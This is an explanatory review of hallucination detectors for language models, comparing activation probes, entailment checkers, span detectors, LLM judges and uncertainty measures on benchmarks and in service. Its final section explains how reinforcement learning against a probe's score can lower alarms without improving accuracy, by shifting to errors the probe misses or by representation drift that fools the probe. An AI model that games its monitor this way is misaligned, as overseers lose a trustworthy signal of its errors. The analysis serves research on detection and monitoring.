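An operator who has no labelled answers, or no access to a model's hidden states, can check the text instead of using a probe. If the question comes with documents, the usual text-based checkers are entailment models, span detectors and judge models. Without documents, the main alternatives to a probe are measures of the model's uncertainty and pipelines that search the web for evidence.

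Only a probe that reads the generator's activations has information that no text-based checker can get. The Grounding Probe reads an observer model, which receives the same documents, question and answer as a text-based checker, so if the probe does better, it must be because of how it uses that text.

### How the other detectors work

An entailment model estimates whether a document supports a claim. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter language model to check claims one sentence at a time. A sentence passes if at least one supplied document supports all of it.

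Labelled examples of real errors are scarce, so GPT-4 wrote training data for MiniCheck, a checker that reads only the text. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination. If the fact is that a bridge opened in 1932, the sentences might be "The bridge opened in the same year as the stadium" and "The stadium opened in 1932." GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both sentences and another that left one out, so that only the first document supports the claim. On a benchmark of ten datasets with human labels, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. MiniCheck does not show which part of a sentence is wrong. A sentence such as "She resigned in May" may also be hard to check without the one before it.

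A span detector marks the individual words in an answer that appear unsupported. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) fine-tunes ModernBERT, a small model whose attention runs in both directions, so its hidden state at each word also reflects the words that follow. The detector reads the documents, the question and the finished answer, and gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported. Neighbouring tokens above 0.5 form a highlighted span. The detector resembles a token-level probe because its last step is a classifier on hidden states, but training changes the whole network, not just the last step. Kovács and Recski later co-wrote the Grounding Probe paper.

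A judge model is a general language model instructed to decide whether the documents support the answer. An operator can change the definition of an error by editing the instruction, and the judge can explain its verdict. Ranking answers also requires a graded score, which can be the probability the judge assigns to the word "Yes" or a confidence figure it writes out. Hsiao (2026) notes in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that among the GPT, Claude and Gemini flagships, only GPT models still expose token probabilities. Hsiao's prompts warn the judge that it has been overconfident and ask it to reason first, in one version by arguing both sides. On nine grounding tasks, these prompts cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%.

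Uncertainty measures need no labels, but the simplest ones need the generator's token probabilities. Token entropy, −Σ p ln p over the possible next tokens, is 0.06 if the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, and 0.69 if it gives two tokens 50% each. Perplexity is higher when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it wrote. Semantic entropy needs only repeated answers to the same question, so it also works on a closed model. All three can miss an error that the model makes confidently.

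SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, checks each claim in a long answer against web searches. The original version used GPT-3.5-turbo and Google Search, according to *HalluLens* (2025). SAFE can catch a false claim that the generator, an observer and a judge would all accept, because it retrieves evidence that none of them has. But the number of checks grows quickly. For FActScore, a similar pipeline, Tang, Laban and Durrett count 26 to 41 facts in biographies of 110 to 150 words. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

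Obeso and colleagues did not compare their entity probes with SAFE. Their test labels come from a model with web search, so their results treat a search-based checker's labels as correct and can't tell us how much accuracy a probe loses by not searching.

### Results on the same RAGTruth answers

Rathmayr and colleagues ran several detectors on the same 2,700 test answers:

| Detector | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
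|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, asked outright | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| LettuceDetect-base | 0.840 | 0.751 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Grounding Probe, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Grounding Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| 14B probe averaged with LettuceDetect-large | 0.924 | 0.820 |

The 14B probe ranks answers better than LettuceDetect-large, as measured by AUROC, but its F1 is lower. Changing the probe's threshold would raise its F1 by at most 0.006, which is too little to close the gap. LettuceDetect is better around the threshold that gives the highest F1. The probe's AUROC is still higher because AUROC also counts other thresholds, where the probe does better.

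Most of the probe's lead comes from news summaries, where its AUROC is 0.838 and LettuceDetect's is 0.746. On question answering they are nearly level (0.858 and 0.855). LettuceDetect is ahead on business descriptions (0.897 to 0.880), perhaps because many errors in them can be found by comparing the words with the fields of a record. The probe also leads on answers from five of the six generators, by as much as 0.093 for GPT-3.5, and trails slightly on those from Llama-2-70B.

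MiniCheck's 0.663 probably understates what it can do. Rathmayr and colleagues seem to have given it whole answers, although it is designed to check single sentences. It was also not trained on RAGTruth, unlike the probe and LettuceDetect. A fairer test would split each answer into sentences and use the lowest support score.

The four prompted observers had no training on RAGTruth either, and their AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728 came from a single untuned prompt. Qwen2.5 3B had an F1 of 0.239, apparently because it almost never answered "Yes".

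GPT-4-turbo had the opposite problem in the RAGTruth results that Kovács and Recski list. On business descriptions, its recall was 100% and its precision was 64.3%. Since 64.3% of those answers contain a hallucination, the judge must have flagged every answer.

Some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct, since RAGTruth's annotators seem to have missed many unsupported passages. A general instruction to a judge doesn't specify which small additions those annotators let pass, but a trained detector can learn this from their labels. Part of the probe's lead over prompted judges therefore probably comes from matching the annotators' standard more closely, which matters less to an operator with a different standard.

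The wording of the prompt can also change a judge's score a lot. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that on FaithBench, another benchmark with human labels, OpenAI's o3-mini had a balanced accuracy of 63.3% and 68.8% with two existing prompts and 84.0% with the FaithJudge prompt. This difference of 15 to 21 points is larger than most differences between detectors in this field.

Small checkers can also do poorly on FaithBench. A later MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters ranked first on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, ahead of much larger models from 2024, but its balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 55.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

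### A judge trained on the same labels

Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, allow a cleaner comparison because they used one open model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways. They asked it outright whether an answer was supported, trained probes on its hidden states, and fine-tuned it as a judge. They also tested two fine-tuned encoders, which are small models like the one inside LettuceDetect, and GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model they did not train. The table gives AUROCs, with the best of three probes and the better of two encoders in each column:

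| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth business descriptions | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, asked outright | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 | 0.636 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.816 | 0.630 | 0.796 | 0.777 |
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.784 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, asked outright | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.870 |

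As in the Grounding Probe's tests, the probe does much better than the same model asked directly. Rathmayr and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the hidden state contains information missing from the model's verdict. But their judges were not trained for the task, and a Qwen3-4B judge fine-tuned on labelled answers beat the best probe by 0.055 to 0.090 on RAGTruth. At least part of the gap therefore comes from comparing a trained detector with an untrained one. Fine-tuning can also change what the model computes about the answer, while a probe can only use what the model already computes.

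The SQuAD 2.0 results are less favorable to probes. Qwen3-4B wrote those answers, so the probe read the generator's own hidden states, which GPT-5.4-mini had no access to. GPT-5.4-mini still scored 0.846 without task-specific training, compared with 0.784 for the probe. Access to the hidden states did not make up for the smaller model's weaker reading comprehension, at least for this kind of error.

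The probe's lead over the encoders is less certain than it appears in the table. One encoder, ModernBERT-large, scored 0.802, 0.622 and 0.796 on the three RAGTruth tasks. LettuceDetect-large, which is built on ModernBERT-large, scored 0.855, 0.746 and 0.897 on the same tasks in the Grounding Probe's tests. Against those scores, the SIRIN probe would still lead on questions and summaries but trail on business descriptions.

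Comparing results across the two studies is reasonable because their probes perform similarly. Averaged over the three tasks, the best SIRIN probes score 0.854 and the largest Grounding Probe scores 0.859. GPT-5.4-mini also averages 0.859, and the fine-tuned judge averages 0.929.

The methods are closer at locating errors within an answer. On PsiloQA, a dataset with labelled spans, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.760 for single characters and the fine-tuned judge had 0.758. The passages the judge highlighted overlapped the labelled ones by 69% on average, compared with 61% for the best probe. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B failed completely at marking spans.

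Parchiev and colleagues conclude that probes suit operators with few labeled examples and trained judges suit those with many. Their results support the conclusion about judges. They cite an earlier study for the conclusion about probes, which they did not test themselves because they trained both kinds of detector on the same full training sets. That conclusion is plausible, since a probe has far fewer weights to fit than a judge.

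They also tested what the detectors are worth to an assistant that stores facts from past conversations and retrieves them later. A probe on the assistant's hidden states, or GPT-5.4-mini as a judge, checked each answer against the retrieved memories, and the system withheld the 20% of answers that looked least supported. The table shows the accuracy of the answers that users received:

| Memory system | No check | Probe | Judge |
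|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | 62.4% | 71.7% | 68.8% |
| Mem0 | 37.8% | 39.8% | 42.8% |
| LightMem | 50.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% |

The probe did better than the judge on one of the three systems and worse on the other two. When the task was to check whether the retrieved memories could answer the question, the judge did better on all three. A separate test shows that a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful check. The probe's AUROC for detecting unsupported answers was highest on Mem0 (0.876), but the probe raised accuracy there by only two points. Withholding unsupported answers doesn't prevent errors caused by incomplete or outdated memories, because an answer can be faithful to those memories and still be wrong.

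### How good the strongest judges are

GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and larger judges may do better. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) compares several judges, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with human labels of faithfulness. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with the human labels on both samples (540 and 108 answers) but was too expensive for the full experiment.

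A more expensive judge is not necessarily better on every task. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 624 pairs of claims and cited sources. No judge was best both at deciding whether a source was relevant and at deciding whether it supported the claim. Monperrus (2026) ran a narrower test, of truth rather than grounding, in which leading models identified known errors in AI-written accounts of the author's own life with an F1 of 0.93.

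None of these three studies includes a probe, so they don't show how much better a full-size frontier judge would do than a probe on the same answers. But a small commercial judge matches trained probes on RAGTruth and beats them on SQuAD 2.0, so the best judges are probably more accurate than probes. If so, the main reasons to use probes are that they cost less to run and can flag words before the answer is finished.

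### Uncertainty on long and short answers

Probes compare better with measures of uncertainty. Obeso and colleagues tested both on long answers full of names and dates (LongFact) and on short trivia answers (TriviaQA), with these AUROCs:

| Test | Model | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 |
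| LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 |

On long answers, the linear probe caught 64.5% of the larger model's invented entities at a false positive rate of 10%, compared with 39.2% for semantic entropy. One likely reason is that a model writing freely is often uncertain about wording as well as facts. Several words may fit equally well at the start of a sentence, which raises entropy even if the model has the facts right.

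A trivia answer leaves little room for different wording, so uncertainty about the next token is mostly uncertainty about the fact. For the 8B model, token entropy, which needs no training, beat the linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.938 against 0.918 and recall of 86.3% against 76.5% at the same false positive rate. The test left out questions that the model answered inconsistently, which probably helped entropy, since a model that gives the right answer every time tends to have low entropy on it. A probe with adapters did better than both, with an AUROC of 0.965.

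Han and colleagues report a smaller advantage for probes, which performed about as well on long answers as methods that sample several answers, with up to 100 times less computation. On SQuAD 2.0, by contrast, SIRIN's three best uncertainty measures scored 0.588 to 0.674 on the same Qwen3-4B answers, and a combination of them reached 0.690, compared with 0.784 for the best probe.

Aiersilan reports the widest gap between linear probes and sampling methods, but that test was unfair to sampling because the benchmark supplied the answers. Another measure in the same study, attention entropy, did use the supplied answer and needed no training. It measures how widely the answer's last token spreads its attention. In the first layer, its AUROC was 0.866 to 0.941 on HaluEval's questions, which come with a supporting passage. On the three datasets without a passage, its AUROC never exceeded 0.774,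 even at the best of three layers.

### Why averaging beats passing on doubtful cases

An operator can also combine a probe with a text-based checker. Rathmayr and colleagues took the highest token score from LettuceDetect as its score for the whole answer, then computed

combined score = 0.45 × LettuceDetect + 0.55 × probe.

Combining the probe with LettuceDetect-large raised AUROC to 0.924, from 0.864 for LettuceDetect-large alone and 0.894 for the probe alone. With the smallest observer, the combination still reached 0.915. When each generator's answers were scored separately, the average AUROC over the six generators was 0.826 for LettuceDetect, 0.857 for the probe and 0.896 for the combination.

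Averaging helps if the two detectors make different mistakes. Suppose each has an AUROC of 0.88, and their scores are normally distributed with equal spread within each class. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the average also has an AUROC of 0.88. The AUROC rises to 0.91 if the correlation is 0.5, and to 0.95 if the errors are unrelated. LettuceDetect and the probe were trained on the same labels, so their errors probably overlap, but the combined AUROC of 0.924 suggests that much of the error differs. The combined score also has a lower calibration error, at 0.037, compared with 0.101 for LettuceDetect and 0.073 for the probe.

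Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weight of 0.45 using the test answers, so the F1 of 0.820 is somewhat optimistic. With equal weights, AUROC is practically the same, but F1 drops to 0.804. Both F1 scores are below the 0.839 reported for RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters.

Sending only doubtful answers to the second detector saves computation. In the version that Rathmayr and colleagues tested, a first stage built around LettuceDetect made the final decision on answers it scored below 0.09 or above 0.79, which were about 54% of answers in a larger benchmark run. For the rest, the probe's score replaced the first score. Compared with LettuceDetect-large alone, this routing raised AUROC by 0.019 to 0.029, at most about half the gain from averaging, and lowered the best achievable F1 by 0.026 to 0.042.

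Routing loses information in two ways. Suppose answers are flagged at 0.5, and LettuceDetect gives a fluent fabrication a score of 0.05 while the probe would give it 0.90. Routing doesn't run the probe, so the answer passes, whereas the weighted average of 0.52 would flag it. If LettuceDetect scores a doubtful answer 0.70 and the probe scores it 0.40, routing uses only the probe's score and the answer passes, whereas the weighted average of 0.535 would flag it.

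A third problem, which Rathmayr and colleagues blame for the lower F1, is that routing mixes scores on two scales. Answers settled at the first stage mostly keep scores near zero, while the others get probe scores spread across the middle of the range. The meaning of a score of 0.4 therefore depends on which detector produced it, and no single threshold suits both groups. Trying 72 pairs of routing limits changed AUROC by less than 0.004, so better limits would not have solved this. One flaw in the comparison is that the first stage of the routing system also used word overlap and other simple text features, which the averaged version lacked.

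The probe's contribution might differ if it were paired with a stronger checker. Rathmayr and colleagues paired their probe only with LettuceDetect, and the combination averages 0.901 over RAGTruth's three tasks, while SIRIN's fine-tuned judge averages 0.929 alone. It is unknown whether the probe would also correct the mistakes of a judge that good.

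## Speed, thresholds and false alarms in service

Trained judges are more accurate than probes, so the main reasons to use probes are speed and cost. How much these advantages matter depends on when the score arrives, how many false alarms the probe raises and how the service responds to an alarm.

### Before, during or after the answer

Papers use "real time" for probes that run at different points. A probe can run on the prompt before the model writes anything, which lets the service decline the question, fetch more documents or switch to a stronger model. It can also score each token as the model writes it, or score the finished answer.

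Many services show an answer word by word as the model writes it. A service that checks the finished answer first has to hold back the whole text. In a test in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), Llama-2-7B took 4.3 seconds on average to write an answer. Running an observer model would add at most 0.2 seconds, but the reader would wait about 4.5 seconds for text that could have started appearing almost immediately. The service could instead show the text as it is written and add warnings afterwards, but by then the reader may already have relied on it.

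Scoring an answer as the model writes it avoids most of the delay, but an alarm can still come after the error. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes probes that monitor a medical model with 100 billion parameters for errors such as wrong doses. In answers that contained an error, 55% of the first alarms came by the point where a checker could first have confirmed the error, and the rest came later.

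### Predicting errors from the prompt

Two methods introduced earlier read the model's activations before it answers. HalluTracer, by Guo and colleagues, reads them at the last token of the prompt. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.81 on six models' own answers to TruthfulQA questions. Its other three benchmarks put a finished statement in the prompt, so they don't test whether it can predict hallucinations before the model answers.

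*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* inserts a few trainable vectors among the prompt's tokens and trains them together with a linear probe, leaving the model's weights unchanged. When applied before the model answered, this probe beat an ordinary linear probe that read the finished answer in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The ordinary probe may have been a weak baseline, since it read a single token and used default regularization, which led to severe overfitting in the Grounding Probe's tests. On datasets left out of training, PEP's AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.63. The inserted vectors also alter the hidden states that follow them, so a service would normally need an extra pass over the prompt.

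A probe that reads the hidden state before the model answers can predict how likely a mistake is, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same prompt, because the hidden state is identical in both cases. Suppose a model has an error rate of 20% on half of its questions and 60% on the other half. A probe that perfectly identified the harder questions would have an AUROC of only 0.71 for separating wrong answers from right ones.

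Guo and colleagues' test avoids this limit. Their models always output the most probable token, so each model had only one possible answer per question. A service that samples tokens according to their probabilities would probably get lower scores.

The limit is severe on RAGTruth because six models answered each input. This helps explain why Rathmayr and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0.52 from the observer's last token before the answer. Even so, 0.52 seems too low for a working predictor of difficulty. A probe should at least be able to recognise business descriptions, and a rule that flags all of them would have an AUROC of about 0.72 on the pooled test answers. The way the researchers fitted the probe may partly explain the low figure.

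Probe readings taken before the model answers are better suited to checking whether the supplied documents contain an answer at all, since that depends only on the question and the documents. Parchiev and colleagues tested such answerability checks on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that its passages can't answer. A probe on Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.924 for asking the same model directly and 0.957 for fine-tuning it as a judge. The probe's large advantage over direct questioning in checking finished answers therefore doesn't extend to this task.

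### What a check costs

To write one token, Llama-3.1-8B uses nearly all of its 8 billion weights, about two million times as many as a linear probe has. The cost of a check therefore depends almost entirely on whether it needs another pass through a model, and how many. Rathmayr and colleagues measured most of the following times on an A100 GPU with RAGTruth answers:

| Step | Time per answer |
|---|---|
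| Probe's weighted sum | Under 0.5 ms |
| LettuceDetect, base and large | 53 and 81 ms |
| Observer pass, 3 to 14 billion parameters | 60 to 198 ms |
| Methods that sample several answers | Seconds |

Which detector is faster depends on the length of the text. On RAGTruth the smallest observer was faster than LettuceDetect-large, but in a larger run of mostly shorter texts it took 49 ms and LettuceDetect-large took 37 ms. Combining the two detectors takes longer than the table suggests. Running them at the same time on separate GPUs should take only as long as the slower one, but in a test on one machine it took a third longer.

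Methods that sample answers take five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer, according to Rathmayr and colleagues. They use up to 100 times as many operations as Han and colleagues' factuality probes.

Extracting hidden states from the model can use more resources than running the probe. In the Llama-2-7B test, storing every layer's hidden states for 96 tokens took 24 MB per answer. *HIVE* (2026) reports that capturing hidden states slowed generation by 9.8% in a diffusion language model, which refines many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. Scoring and selecting the captured states then took only 8 ms.

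The Ant Group team avoided most of this overhead by building its probe into the software that runs the model. The probe reads three layers and scores each token for harmful content and hallucination. With prompts of 8,192 tokens and up to 32 requests at once, it added less than 0.5% to the time per token. Scoring the prompt as well increased the time to the first token by about 1% to 2%.

Running a probe therefore costs little, but the operator also has to pay for labels and maintenance. Labelling the long answers for the entity probes cost about $15,000. Updating the generator changes its hidden states, so the operator has to retest any probe that reads them and probably refit it. The operator can reuse old labels for truth or support to refit the probe, but needs newly labelled answers from the updated model to test whether the probe works on them.

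An observer model avoids this refitting. It is also the only option for a customer who receives only text from a closed model. If the operator replaces the observer, recording new hidden states takes less than an hour on one GPU.

### False alarms when errors are rare

The best entity probes by Obeso and colleagues catch about 70% of invented entities in long answers at a false positive rate of 10%. If r is recall, f is the false positive rate and s is the share of entities that are invented, then

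precision = r·s / [r·s + f·(1 − s)].

For 1,000 entities, this gives:

| Share invented | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 30 | 90 | 44% |
| 2% | 14 | 6 | 98 | 12.5% |

As models improve and invent fewer entities, a probe at a fixed threshold becomes less useful, because it catches fewer errors and raises slightly more false alarms. To reach 80% precision when 2% of entities are invented, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.36% with no loss of recall.

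Recall drops quickly as the threshold rises. Ant Group's medical probes caught 51.7% of harmful answers at a false positive rate of up to 10%, 32.4% at up to 5% and 12.0% at up to 1%. Ant Group reports a precision of 92% at the loosest setting, but its figures imply that about 70% of the test answers were harmful. If only 2% were harmful, precision would be about 10% at the loosest setting and 20% at the strictest.

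The same effect helps explain the Grounding Probe's F1 of about 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contained hallucinations. The first row of the table above corresponds to a higher F1, 0.54. If the Grounding Probe also caught 70% of the bad answers, an F1 of 0.40 would mean only 28% of its alarms were correct. Averaging the scores of the Grounding Probe and LettuceDetect-large raised F1 to between 0.56 and 0.58, so a better detector helps considerably, but many errors remain.

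False alarms also accumulate within a long answer. The answers that Prasad and colleagues checked contained 42 supported details on average. At a false positive rate of 10%, such an answer would have about four false alarms. If false alarms were independent, the chance of none would be about 1%.

### Choosing a threshold

A probe's probabilities are correct only for a particular rate of errors. Suppose a probe is well calibrated on data in which 35% of answers are bad, but an operator uses it where only 10% are. Even if the distributions of scores for good and bad answers stay the same, a score of 0.5 now corresponds to a 17% chance that the answer is bad, and a 50% chance corresponds to a score of 0.83. An operator who knows the new rate can correct the probabilities without retraining the probe, but estimating that rate requires some labelled answers from the service.

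With calibrated probabilities, the best threshold depends only on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a bad answer does k times as much harm as a false alarm, the service should flag every answer whose probability of being bad exceeds 1/(1 + k). The threshold is 0.2 for k = 4 and 0.8 for k = 1/4, where a false alarm does four times as much harm as a miss.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. It chooses the threshold that minimizes a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Using only the first two weights, a probe with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate would have a weighted error of 50 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.30 = 6.5. A probe that never raised an alarm would have a weighted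 error of 5, so using no probe would be better. Highlighting a correct date by mistake does less harm than refusing a legitimate request, so these weights would penalize false alarms too heavily for many uses of a hallucination probe.

A threshold that suits short texts can fail on long ones. One of the Gemini probes, which relies on the highest-scoring tokens, wrongly flagged 1.9% of ordinary short prompts but 44% of ordinary prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, because each extra token is another chance of a high score. A linear probe that averaged scores over all tokens wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the long prompts, but it missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts because averaging diluted their scores. Hallucination probes use the same two ways of combining token scores, so an operator should check the false alarm rate separately for short and long answers.

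### Responding to an alarm

The mildest response to an alarm is to highlight the suspect words and let the reader decide. A false alarm then distracts the reader only briefly, but readers may learn to ignore highlights that are usually wrong.

The service could also search for evidence on the flagged items. Low precision matters less here, because the search can clear the false alarms. In the example with 2% invented entities, the probe flags 112 of the 1,000 entities. Checking only those would take about a ninth of the work of checking all of them and could find 14 of the 20 invented ones. The other six would reach the reader unchecked.

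Another response is to send doubtful cases to a slower and more accurate checker. In the Gemini team's version, the probe classifies the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the uncertain ones. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. In Rathmayr and colleagues' tests, sending doubtful answers from LettuceDetect to the Grounding Probe worked less well than averaging the two scores. Both detectors are fast enough to run on every answer, so routing saves little. Routing makes more sense when the second checker is too expensive to run every time.

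A service can also change how the model continues. When Ant Group's medical probes raise an alarm, the system runs a second version of the model, trained to make medical errors, alongside the original for up to 64 tokens and lowers the probability of tokens that the second version favours. Of the answers that would have contained an error, 12% became safe and another 13% became uncertain, while 2.5% of the safe answers got worse. The team estimates that running the second version only after an alarm raises the average time per request from 37.3 to 39.2 seconds, compared with 60.9 seconds if it runs throughout.

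### Declining to answer

The strictest response is to withhold the answer. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using probes with adapters and a strong penalty on changes to the model's output. The system checked each token's score as the model wrote, and if any score exceeded the threshold, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know".

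Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold made the system answer fewer questions but get a larger share of those right. The same happened with all the other models tested.

Obeso and colleagues estimate that meaningfully reducing hallucinations would mean losing about half of the correct answers, which they call impractical for users who want both accuracy and help. Out of 1,000 questions, the unmonitored model answers at most about 240 correctly and at least 560 incorrectly. If the probe removed half of the correct answers, it would also have to remove about 440 of the incorrect ones for even half of the remaining answers to be correct. Most of the model's answers to these questions were wrong, so the loss of correct answers can't be explained by errors being rare.

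Parchiev and colleagues got a better exchange from an assistant that answers from stored conversations. They placed one check before the answer, to see whether the retrieved memories could answer the question, and another after it, to see whether the memories supported the answer. For every 1,000 questions, their results on the SimpleMem memory system correspond to these counts:

| Checks | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | No answer |
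|---|---|---|---|
| None | 624 | 376 | 0 |
| Probe after the answer | 574 | 226 | 200 |
| Probes before and after | 515 | 155 | 330 |
| GPT-5.4-mini before and after | 508 | 133 | 359 |

Together, the two probes cut wrong answers by 59% and right answers by 18%. The accuracy of the answers given rose from 62.4% to 76.8%, while GPT-5.4-mini reached 79.3% by declining slightly more questions. One likely reason the trade-off was better than on SimpleQA is that these probes can compare the answer with the memories, whereas a SimpleQA probe has to rely on what the model learned in training. Checking finished answers with a probe also helped more on SimpleMem than on the other memory systems.

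Whether declining to answer is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, using both probes raises the assistant's net benefit per 1,000 questions from 248 without checks to 360. If a wrong answer does only a tenth as much harm, using both probes lowers the net benefit from 586 to about 500.

### Probes in live services

Google runs activation probes in public versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. These probes read the user's prompt to detect misuse, not the model's answer to detect hallucination. Their use shows that a large company can run probes at scale, but not that hallucination probes are accurate enough to be useful.

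As of December 2026, there appears to be no public documentation of hallucination probes in live services. Companies may use them without saying so.

The tools for such a service already exist. The Ant Group team has released its probes for 29 open models. It has also released versions of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, that compute the probes' scores as the model generates text. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM. One of its demonstrations is a probe that scores each prompt for hallucination risk before the model generates the first token of its answer.

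Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. The hallucination score had an average AUROC of 0.73 across seven sets of questions on answers written by the larger of Ant Group's test models. It ranged from 0.86 on SQuAD to 0.49, no better than guessing, on a set of varied reasoning problems. Obeso and colleagues consider their entity probes too unreliable for production, even though the probes score higher on long answers.

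## What happens when a model is trained on a probe's score

A probe's score takes very little computation, so a developer could use it to train a model as well as to check its answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Rewarding factual answers normally takes a lot of work because every claim needs checking. A probe could supply the reward with much less work, but it is an imperfect measure of truth, and training favours anything that lowers the probe's hallucination score.

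### How training can lower an alarm

Suppose a model writes that a bridge opened in 1932. The real year is 1935, and the probe gives the sentence a high hallucination score of 0.8. If training penalises high scores, any of these changes would avoid the penalty:

- The model becomes more accurate. It writes 1935 or leaves the year out.
- The model moves to errors that the probe already missed. It makes a different false claim, which scores 0.2.
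- The model's hidden states change. It still writes 1932, but the same sentence now scores 0.2.

The change in hidden states is called representation drift. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) measures it by running the same text through the trained model and the original. Drift is the probe's score on the trained model's hidden states minus its score on the original's, which is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in the example.

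Scoring the new answers with the original model shows how much of a drop in the probe's score comes from changes in the text and how much comes from drift in the model's activations. If the average score falls from 0.70 to 0.20 during training, and the new answers score 0.45 when run through the original model, then half of the drop comes from the text and half from drift. Only an independent fact-check can show whether the new text is more accurate or contains errors that the probe misses.

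Drift is particularly worrying because other tools that read hidden states may fail too, with no visible sign in the model's text. Ordinary distribution shift can also break a probe, but unlike training on the probe's score, it doesn't select for the probe's mistakes.

### Corrections graded through a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues used probes to train Gemma-3-12B to repair its own long answers. When their monitoring probes flag a detail, a separate prompt points it out to the model. The model then chooses whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim, and writes a short passage to do so. Two other probes grade the passage. One estimates the chance that a correction fixes the error without adding a new one, and the other the chance that a retraction withdraws the right claim.

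These reward probes were trained on about 630,000 of the original model's attempts, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had graded using web search. Only 15% of the attempted corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of the retractions. To stop the model from always retracting, Prasad and colleagues capped the reward at 0.65 for a retraction and 0.95 for a correction. The original model also judged whether each passage was readable and specific, and a passage that failed got no reward or a small penalty.

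The reward probes score each passage using hidden states from a frozen copy of the original model. Training can change what the model writes, but not how the frozen copy represents a given passage, so changes in the trained model's own hidden states don't by themselves raise the reward. A passage that exploits the probes' mistakes could still get a high reward.

After 360 training steps, hallucinations were 58% lower than in the original model's answers. This figure requires the monitoring probes to run while the model writes. For each flagged detail, the model writes 32 passages, and the system takes a majority vote on whether to correct, retract or maintain. It then inserts the highest-scoring passage of that type into the answer. The published counts also show how much the original model gains from the same monitoring with one passage per detail:

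| Source of the reduction, in percentage points | Original model, one passage | Trained model, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors without any help | 0 | 10 |
| Fewer errors after corrections appear in the text | 26 | 35 |
| Flagged errors resolved by the corrections | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 31 | 58 |

More than half of the reduction therefore does not require training. The largest part comes from an indirect effect: after a model corrects itself in the text, it makes fewer errors in the rest of the answer. Training still adds a lot, but generating 32 passages adds very little, since the trained model reaches about 57% with one. Fine-tuning the model directly on the graded passages worked less well. It gave a 39% reduction in a single run and did not improve the model's unaided answers.

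The original model wrote 17.5 unsupported details per answer, and the full system reduced this to the equivalent of 7.4. The second figure treats a retracted error as removed, although the reader doesn't learn the right fact.

The trained model also accepted the monitor's flags too readily. When the monitor wrongly flagged a true detail, the original model stood by the detail 29% to 44% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. Training rewarded only corrections and retractions, so it didn't encourage the model to defend a claim. These false alarms occurred about once per answer, and the 58% figure includes each one as a new error. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction near the start disrupted the rest of the text.

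Other side effects were small. The trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6). Its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Gemini rated the trained model's unaided answers better 50.9% of the time.

### The cost of probes and judges as rewards

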